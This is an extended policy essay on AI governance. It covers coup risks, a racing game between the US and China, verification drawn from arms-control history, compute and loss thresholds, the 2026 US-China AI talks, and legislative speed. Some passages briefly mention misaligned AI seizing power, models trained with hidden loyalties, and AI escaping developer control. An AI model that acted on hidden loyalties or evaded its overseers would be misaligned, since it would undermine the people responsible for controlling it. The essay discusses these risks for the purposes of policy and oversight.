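Many of these safeguards depend on people who might be the threat. An auditor who reports to a company's board, as under the White House accord, is badly placed to expose the chief executive. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections, but they think that some would survive and that leaders may never consider a coup without an easy opportunity. They also argue that even powerful people have good reason to support strong rules now, because nobody yet knows who would be in a position to seize power.

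Would-be dictators would also face obstacles. Robot armies take time to build, and companies with models of similar strength could expose or resist one another. The plotters would also have to trust their AI. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the report, one commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. That risk might deter cautious plotters, but it makes any who ignore it more dangerous.

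Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is much higher when one AI project is far ahead, and they advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need it to reduce other risks. This conflicts with the proposal for a singleton. A world authority that ran the only advanced AI project could stop every outside defector, but its own leaders would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

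### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate, and others are about what people should value.

| Argument | What observation could help to settle | What remains a judgement of value |
|---|---|---|
| Only a world authority is enough | How much harm one group could do with a given model, and how many chips it would need | How much freedom to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe |
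| World government is the greater danger | Whether federations and international bodies have kept to limited mandates | Whether lasting tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction |
| Governments will stop heeding people | Labour's share of income, the sources of tax revenue, and how much police and military work AI does | Whether a comfortable life without political influence is a serious loss |
| A small group could seize power | Whether auditors can find loyalties that other researchers have deliberately hidden in test models | How much efficiency or secrecy to sacrifice to keep control dispersed |

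Labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a steep and lasting fall would be a useful warning. To show that voters were losing power, researchers would also need to check whether governments that relied less on people's work had become less responsive to what those people wanted.

The probabilities that matter most, that a world authority would turn tyrannical and that the lack of one would end in catastrophe, are harder to observe because the next century will happen only once. Even people who agreed on both probabilities could disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks survivors of a tyranny might eventually recover their freedom will accept more risk of tyranny to prevent extinction than someone who expects AI to keep the tyrants in power forever.

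## Can rival states reach an agreement and check that it is kept?

Two governments can both fear advanced AI and still race to build it. A simple game makes clear when they would race, and how good inspections would have to be to stop them. Imagine that the United States and China each choose once, in secret, between racing and holding back:

- A state that races alone wins 10, and the state that held back gets 0.
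- If both race or both hold back, each gets 5.
- A catastrophe wipes out these gains and costs each side 20, whoever caused it.

Suppose racing brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, whether one state races or both do. If its rival holds back, a state can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from racing but only 5 from holding back too, so each is tempted to cheat. If its rival races, a state can expect 2.5 from racing too and −2 from holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2.5 when they could have had 5.

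At a 30% chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 1, less than the 5 from mutual restraint. A state that trusts its rival to hold back now does better by holding back as well. A state that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing is then worth −2.5 and holding back −6. This version is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. The game becomes a stag hunt when the risk rises above one in six, the point at which racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 5.

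Inspections can deter cheating even when the risk of catastrophe is too low for trust alone to be enough. Suppose early detection lets the other side catch up, which cuts the cheat's prize from 10 to 5. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a cheat can then expect 2.5 if caught and 7 if not. A 44% chance of detection lowers the average to 5, which removes the advantage of cheating.

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing alone | Chance of detection that removes the gain |
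|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 | 95% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 74% |
| 10% | 7.0 | 44% |
| 15% | 5.5 | 12% |
| 30% | 1.0 | None needed |

The governments that worry least about AI therefore need the best inspections. Much of the argument over whether verification is "good enough" may be about how dangerous AI is. How good verification must be depends on how dangerous each government believes AI to be, and the two governments may disagree.

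The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 90 instead of 20, the switch would come at 5% instead of one in six, so someone who takes extinction seriously has reason to hold back even at quite low odds. The example also leaves out that real states can race a little or a lot, that a country nine months behind still ends up with something, and that two racers may be more dangerous than one.

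Repeated dealings also help states cooperate. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, works out when the threat of ending cooperation is enough to sustain it. In the game above, with a 10% risk and a rival that would answer one betrayal by racing forever, holding back is the better choice if each state sees at least a 44% chance of another round. But the winner of a race to superintelligence might not have to play another round.

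*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that first appeared in 2013, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much care to take. Taking care slows a team down, but a disaster is more likely if the winner took less care. The danger can rise with more teams or greater enmity between them. More surprisingly, it can also rise when teams have more information, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners. The model doesn't include an agreement that information could help enforce, so it isn't an argument against inspections. But it suggests that inspectors should report whether a rival is keeping to a limit and reveal as little as possible about how close that rival is to winning.

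### What arms control suggests

Dasdan compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and finds that conditions are worse for AI on most of them. The ratings are one person's judgement, but the history shows where the difficulties are.

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. It could inspect any country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Ten of the Commission's 12 members voted for the plan that December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet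 Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Baruch Plan would have made checking fairly easy. Bomb material required uranium and huge plants, and only an international authority could lawfully have run such plants, so any other plant would have been evidence of cheating. AI also depends on a few suppliers, since TSMC and ASML dominate advanced chipmaking. But companies around the world already run large data centres for ordinary purposes, so finding one isn't evidence of cheating. The political problem has changed much less. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first. Amodei's plan to seek China's cooperation while keeping the export controls could run into the same dispute.

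The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is backed by inspections. Members without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure their nuclear material, compare it with their records, seal containers and install cameras. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and to do so within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon.

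Nuclear agreements can be checked because bomb material is scarce, hard to produce and radioactive. Advanced chips are also scarce and hard to produce, but an inspector who finds one still doesn't know what it has been computing. The same chip could answer customers' questions one day and train a banned model the next. A trained model is even harder to control because, unlike plutonium, it can be copied.

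The IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, largely because inspectors visited only the sites Iraq had declared. States later agreed to give inspectors wider powers. In North Korea, inspectors took measurements in 1992 that contradicted the government's account of its plutonium, but North Korea still left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. In terms of the game, inspectors caught the cheating, but other states could not stop North Korea from collecting most of the prize.

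The treaty also does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the two countries leading in AI. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country for 13 years. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues from this history that rivals who let each other count warheads could also inspect AI companies. The history suggests that rivals might let inspectors in, but a forbidden line of research is much harder to recognise than a missile.

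The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

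Compliance is hard to check in biology because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a small laboratory can do a great deal of harm. Inspectors have partly solved the problem of checking nuclear technology, but not biology. AI resembles nuclear technology when it needs vast data centres, and biology when someone improves an algorithm or runs a finished model on a few chips. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, AI becomes more like biology and therefore harder to check.

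Rivals can work on verification methods before they agree on a treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) mentions the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms control. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could be used to measure the size of a blast. Two years later both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests.

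### How ready the checks are

The AI equivalents are at very different stages:

| Check | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts from factory and sales records | Chips missing from declared sites | Could begin now for new chips; harder for chips already sold |
| Data-centre inspections and cameras | Undeclared chips, hidden rooms, missing equipment | Methods exist, but the host has to let inspectors in |
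| Workload checks | How much computing goes into building stronger models | Designs exist, but a hostile state would be a much harder case than a company |
| Inspectors inside AI companies | Forbidden research | Needs no new technology, but requires extraordinary access |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, large or small | Possible now, but people need protection |
| Monitoring technology that protects secrets | Rule-breaking, without exposing a company's methods | Not yet reliable against a determined state |

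Checking an agreement would naturally begin with counting chips. AI Frontiers suggests requiring the main chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, comparing these with the chips each country declares, and checking further with satellite images and electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so the suppliers of those parts can also help expose hidden data centres.

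A government that relied only on satellite images could misjudge the computing power of a known site by a factor of two, as Epoch AI's wide range of estimates for Huawei's Horinger data centre showed. Records and visits would narrow the range, though records are less useful for chips that dealers have already resold several times.

Inspectors could use the nuclear agency's methods inside data centres without any scientific advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. Many data centres already have security cameras, which could also show whether anyone had removed or tampered with chips.

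Knowing where a chip is still leaves open what it is doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a method for companies that have promised to slow down:

1. The company logs every job its chips run, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the model involved and the purpose.
2. It adjusts the hours for the power of each chip, so that an hour on a new chip counts for more than an hour on an old one.
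3. It separates research that makes models more capable from everything else, such as safety research and serving customers.
4. It publishes the share of computing that goes to each, and auditors check the logs.

In one example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable. Under the agreement, it uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers. This would cut the compute for research on stronger models by about 70%.

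Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to manipulate it. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure, but this is an estimate, not the result of a trial. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a reported share of 20% could hide a true share of 26%, which would still be a large reduction from 66%. Someone must also decide what counts as making a model more capable, and honest auditors could disagree because safety research often involves building better models to study.

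Some of this work has begun without a treaty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. The company's embedded evaluators could learn in a friendly setting which records are useful and which are easy to misread, before rival states try placing evaluators in each other's labs.

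AI Frontiers proposes going straight to "whole-lab inspection" between rival states. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies. They could question staff, examine hardware and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything. Companies already record much of this for their own purposes, and AI agents could help search it. Inspectors could then enforce rules that cannot be checked by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on AI research by themselves.

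One difficulty is that the inspectors would see each company's most valuable secrets. AI Frontiers argues that these leak anyway, because employees change jobs and foreign spies are hard to keep out. This is partly true, but a government whose companies already lose secrets to theft may still refuse to let inspectors see them. Efficient training methods could also spread beyond the monitored data centres, as they could with Plan A's open research.

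Privacy-protecting technology would ease the problem by confirming that chips had obeyed a rule without revealing anything else, but it is not ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that many of the ideal tools were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often take their place. Scher also led the draft treaty discussed earlier, which helps explain why it relies so heavily on inspectors. States can verify an agreement now if they accept intrusion, or wait for less intrusive methods that research may not deliver.

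Whistleblowers could reveal some violations that technical monitoring misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that spreading training over many small sites makes hidden clusters harder to find, but that a whistleblower could still expose it. A large secret project needs many engineers, and any of them might report it. An engineer who reported a company's secret project to a domestic regulator might lose their job, while one who reported a government's project to a foreign inspector could be charged with espionage. An agreement would have to make such reports lawful in both countries and offer informants somewhere safe to live, and even then few people in China might trust that they would be protected.

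Any of these checks could fail against a government determined to evade it, since that government controls the sites, the staff and the local records. Combining checks helps because a cheat has to get past all of them. If three independent checks each have a 20% chance of catching a secret project, the chance that at least one catches it is 49%. That is just above the 44% needed in the game at a 10% risk of catastrophe. Real checks would not be fully independent, because one well-run deception could defeat several at once.

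Inspectors also have to catch the project in time. At the efficiency assumed in the Scher draft, a data centre the size of Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Annual visits would be too infrequent to catch a run that short, and even the IAEA's one-month target would be too slow. Verification would require continuous monitoring, or at least inspectors who live near the site.

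### What a compute limit misses

Regulators have used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify the most advanced models, including in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said on social media that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, he added that many had taken far fewer and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

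A rule that begins at 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of the year's models from one of the world's leading developers. The EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, probably catches more of them. The Scher draft would have banned any that exceeded its ceiling of 10²⁴, so the disclosure alone does not show that a low limit would fail. It does mean that, under a low limit, lawmakers would have to give up or closely supervise many more useful models to be sure of stopping the dangerous ones.

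The next day, in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the user backslashN called the news really bad for agreements that depend on counting compute. Plan A, for example, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than expected, more unmonitored clusters are large enough to exploit those algorithms. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so its pause could not last as long.

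A third user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He thinks the compute that dangerous abilities require is what matters for a treaty. He is right that the average Claude model isn't the one to worry about. But the compute required for any given ability keeps falling as algorithms improve, so his point affects how long a threshold will work more than whether it will eventually fail.

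The final training run also accounts for only part of the computing needed to develop a model, because developers run many experiments to find a good method. A cheat with a stolen or published method could skip most of these experiments, and so do more with a hidden cluster than the original developer could have with the same chips.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring the model instead. In November he published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often convert loss into "perplexity". A model with a perplexity of ten is about as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company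 would cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI.

Limits on loss have an advantage over limits on compute, because a better algorithm lowers the loss and so brings the company closer to the limit. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's losses too, but warned of drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could produce a far more capable agent without changing its loss. Rivals would also need to test their models on the same text, and a state that distrusted the reported score would want access to the model to run the test itself.

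Anthropic's charts include three models from August, September and November that it had not released. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to disclose it. A treaty that required testing only at release would not have covered any of the three, or any research they were already doing inside the company.

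No single threshold is likely to work for long. An agreement could combine a low compute threshold for finding sites worth inspecting, tests of what models can do, and limits like those of Dean and Larsen, which apply to all of a company's research computing, not just one large run. Officials would have to adjust all of these often, and the more they adjust, the more the two governments must trust each other's experts, or at least meet regularly.

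### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May, and the two governments announced several new channels for consultation. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much these channels would achieve. Both sides' documents from the visit are worth comparing, because the American fact sheet listed shared positions on Iranian and North Korean nuclear weapons that Chinese statements did not confirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

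News broke on 21 July that the two governments planned to discuss AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest to fear that China was getting ahead. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gave a better reason for talks. China has spent four years building a system that requires companies to register and test their models, so Americans could learn from its officials' practical experience. American researchers, in turn, may be ahead on some safety tests. However, the Chinese rules have mostly dealt with what chatbots say, and a test for forbidden political content is little help in detecting a model that can escape its developer's control.

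On 8 September, before the next summit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Xi still made a state visit to Washington later that month, and both governments published what they had agreed.

The United States and China put commitments on AI in writing in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and commit both sides to setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. The White House fact sheet calls the subject "super intelligence". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides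 had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text says "AI".

The agreement on the channel leaves out most of what would make it useful. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents the two sides would have to report and what they would have to tell each other. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for instance, Washington might see a small corporate accident while Beijing saw an attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither the channel agreement nor the memorandum limits what anyone may build or allows inspections.

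In remarks made between September and November, Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), and Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised expectations for the next meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be valuable because a shared test is a first step towards a shared way to check whether a limit is being kept.

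Six days later, and three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that China had ordered few because it wanted to build its own.

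Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His wording leaves the scope unclear. He spoke first of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a single target, and then of a ban on autonomy for "major military actions", which might not. Udinmwen reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

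The US and Chinese governments made a narrower promise on a firmer basis, in writing, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024. Both stated that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise comes with a way to check it, and this one would be exceptionally hard to check because inspectors would have to examine the software that commands another country's forces.

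Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By then the incident channel will be nearly three months old. If the two governments need that long to define an "incident", they will struggle to keep a technical limit up to date. But they went from no official dialogue on AI under Trump to a written commitment in a few months, during a trade dispute and amid accusations of theft. This is evidence that they can talk while competing, though not yet that either would give something up.

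### What would settle the question

Two governments that wanted to limit very large training runs could probably check each other's compliance today, mainly by admitting inspectors. Whether they will want to is much less certain, and so is how long large runs will remain the right thing to check.

A trial modelled on the 1988 experiment would be the most informative. Each country would open one data centre to the other's inspectors. A separate team would secretly introduce violations, such as undeclared chips or mislabelled jobs, and record how many the inspectors found and how quickly. If they found three-quarters of the violations within days, then in the game described above even a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% would have little to gain from cheating. If they found one in ten, advocates of a treaty would need to improve the technology before working on the diplomacy.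 Companies with embedded evaluators could run the same trial next month without asking either government.

Researchers could also track the least compute needed to reproduce a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a complex cyberattack without help, and publish the trend each year without publishing the method. If that amount stays above what a few hundred chips can do in a year, inspectors will have hardware to find. If it falls to what a small company can buy unnoticed, an agreement between two states will fail even if both keep it, and the effort should go into defences.

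If Washington and Beijing are willing to reach an agreement, it will show in the documents they produce and the concessions they make. A text that defines an AI incident and sets a deadline for reporting it would be a modest advance. It would be a much larger one if a government reported an incident that embarrassed it. The clearest sign would be a trade in which Washington relaxed some chip controls and Beijing let inspectors see where the chips went, because each side would have given up something it values. If several more summits produce only officials' recollections of what the presidents said, the sceptics will have the stronger case.

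## Can democratic decisions be made at the speed of AI?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3. The Act entered into force in August 2024, 39 months later. By then ChatGPT had been available for 20 months, and lawmakers had added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft had barely mentioned. Developers of those models had to start complying in August 2025.

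The Act's "high-risk" rules are taking even longer. They cover, for example, software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

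| Rule | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Takes effect | Months from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, entry into force | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | 39 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

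Congress has passed no comparable law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that the plan would have blocked the states without putting any federal law in place. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering making it binding. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) points out that Democrats take control of both houses in January. They will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to pass a law.

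Meanwhile, new models have been arriving faster. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 came 29 months later, and GPT-6 came only about a year after that. Version numbers are partly marketing, and models also change a lot between them. By 3 December the latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Anthropic had produced three unreleased models between August and November. The 12 months that California needed now span about one numbered generation, or eight of Anthropic's internal models at that rate.

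SB 53 still does surprisingly well on timing. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to send the state a summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Claude was leading under 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so the rule was in force before AI-led research was routine. But it only requires companies to report. The law also does badly on revision, because it relies on a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which becomes less useful as algorithms improve. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

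### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are obvious, people have organised their work and cities around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

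AI leaves very little time between the two stages. Lifland and colleagues are confident that governments should slow AI down aggressively at about the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. But they warn that by the time everyone agrees a company has reached that point, it may have passed more dangerous ones. The UN's scientific panel gave a similar warning about waiting for conclusive evidence.

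Collingridge advised policymakers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and to keep looking for mistakes. A reporting duty like California's fits this advice well, since the legislature could repeal it next year with little loss. Publishing the parameters of a dangerous model would be very hard to correct.

The dilemma also applies to dictators and expert committees, because they can't foresee a technology's effects either. So replacing elected lawmakers with someone faster would remove only part of the delay.

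### Where the time goes

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Treebeard is slow by nature, but much of the delay in these laws has other causes.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction. The governor took another six months to sign it, while negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and companies then got a year to prepare. The legislature's work took about a seventh of the total time. Before passing its current law, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took 23 months rather than 12.

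Some of Europe's delay came from democratic bargaining. A parliament and 27 governments had to agree, and in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the models behind chatbots. The postponement of the high-risk rules was different, because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and more than 40 European companies had lobbied for a delay. A faster vote would not have produced the standards, though more publicly employed engineers might have.

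China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The regulator was using powers it already had under existing laws. A democracy can give an agency such powers too, so this speed does not necessarily show an advantage of authoritarian government.

Democracies can also act quickly in an emergency. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's parliament voted 119 to one to ban most semi-automatic weapons, and the ban was in force within a month. A year later, the US Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

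In both cases the harm was obvious and few lawmakers opposed acting. But the speed left New Zealanders only about two days to comment on the bill. AI might cause a similar shock and prompt a similar response, but a government that relies on this risks a first disaster it can't recover from.

### Ways to decide faster

Legislatures can save time by passing a broad law once and letting an agency update the details. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models by itself. The change stands unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. Amodei's proposed American law would similarly let an agency substantially lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait before companies use a new model to improve the next.

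The drawback of delegation is that unelected officials make important decisions, often in proceedings that only lobbyists follow. Delegation isn't always fast either. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and respond to comments, which often takes more than a year. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so court disputes over a vague law could last longer than Congress would have needed to pass a precise one.

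A legislature can also approve a response in advance and let a measured event trigger it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes "if-then" pacing. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. Elected representatives could debate the thresholds before any company reached them, and the response would not have to wait for another vote.

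This gives a lot of power to whoever does the measuring. METR and Anthropic looked at the same models and disagreed about whether the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a law had attached a penalty to that threshold, Anthropic would have had an even stronger reason to argue.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and it was still in force 45 years later because every president since had renewed it. A safer design would make any limit imposed by the trigger lapse after, say, 90 days unless the legislature voted to keep it.

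Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless lawmakers renew it, have a mixed record. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It set 16 of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then extended them briefly before making 14 permanent. The deadline made lawmakers review the powers, but they kept nearly all of them.

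When a law limits AI, the opposite danger is that the sunset clause works and the limit lapses at a bad moment. Lifland and colleagues say that a long international slowdown would build up "dry tinder", including chips that companies own but aren't using to improve their models. If the agreement dissolved, companies could use all of these chips for research at once. An early sunset does little harm in a law that only requires reports, but a law that holds back large amounts of computing power needs to be phased out gradually.

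Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* raises a more basic doubt about whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, because governments may regulate badly. It recommends only preparations that would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research turned out not to be dangerous, which is a sensible test for a law written quickly.

### AI that drafts a group's common ground

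AI might speed up public deliberation itself. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). It worked like this:

1. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a British political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
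2. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner.
4. Members criticised the winning draft in writing, and the system revised it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. In one, with 439 participants, the researchers compared the system with human mediators. Participants preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together, by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

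A 56% preference is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professional facilitators. Members heard from no experts and never spoke to one another, and the system didn't check whether what they wrote was true. The language model it used is now several generations old, so a system built today would probably write better statements, but it would not necessarily be better at helping people learn or change their minds for good reasons.

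DeepMind released code for the system, and towns have since used related tools. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to vote on one another's ideas for the city's future. AI software from Jigsaw, another part of Google, sorted and summarised about 4,000 statements, which would have taken staff weeks to do by hand.

Such tools speed up drafting, but slow drafting didn't hold up the RAISE Act or the high-risk rules. They would help most with triggers and delegated rules, where an agency could consult a few thousand people within days before changing a threshold.

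They also create a new accountability problem. If an assembly used a Google system to write its recommendations on how fast Google may develop AI, members would have good reason to worry about the wording, and no facilitator would answer for it. Organisers could reduce the risk by publishing all the drafts and running the same opinions through models from several developers. Members should vote on the final text in any case.

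### Three kinds of pacing

The other remedy is to slow AI down until democratic decisions can catch up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice, and distinguishes three kinds of pacing:

- **Input limits** put fewer resources, such as compute, into developing AI.
- **Safety gates** require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further.
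- **Speed limits** allow only so much progress at a time.

He thinks lasting pacing would use all three in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety law. Someone could oppose most safety requirements and still want slower progress, because it gives people who defend computer networks time to catch up and makes a drastic government takeover of the industry less likely.

Leicht expects politicians to try to pace AI soon, whether or not anyone has worked out how. If they have no good method, he thinks they will shut down a laboratory or two, or call in the chief executives and tell them "RSI [recursive self-improvement] is now banned". This is plausible, given that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June.

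How much time pacing would give legislatures depends on how slow the new pace is. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, says most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Legislatures are already behind at today's rate, so with pacing of that kind the gap would still widen, but more slowly than it otherwise would.

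### Moving compute away from research

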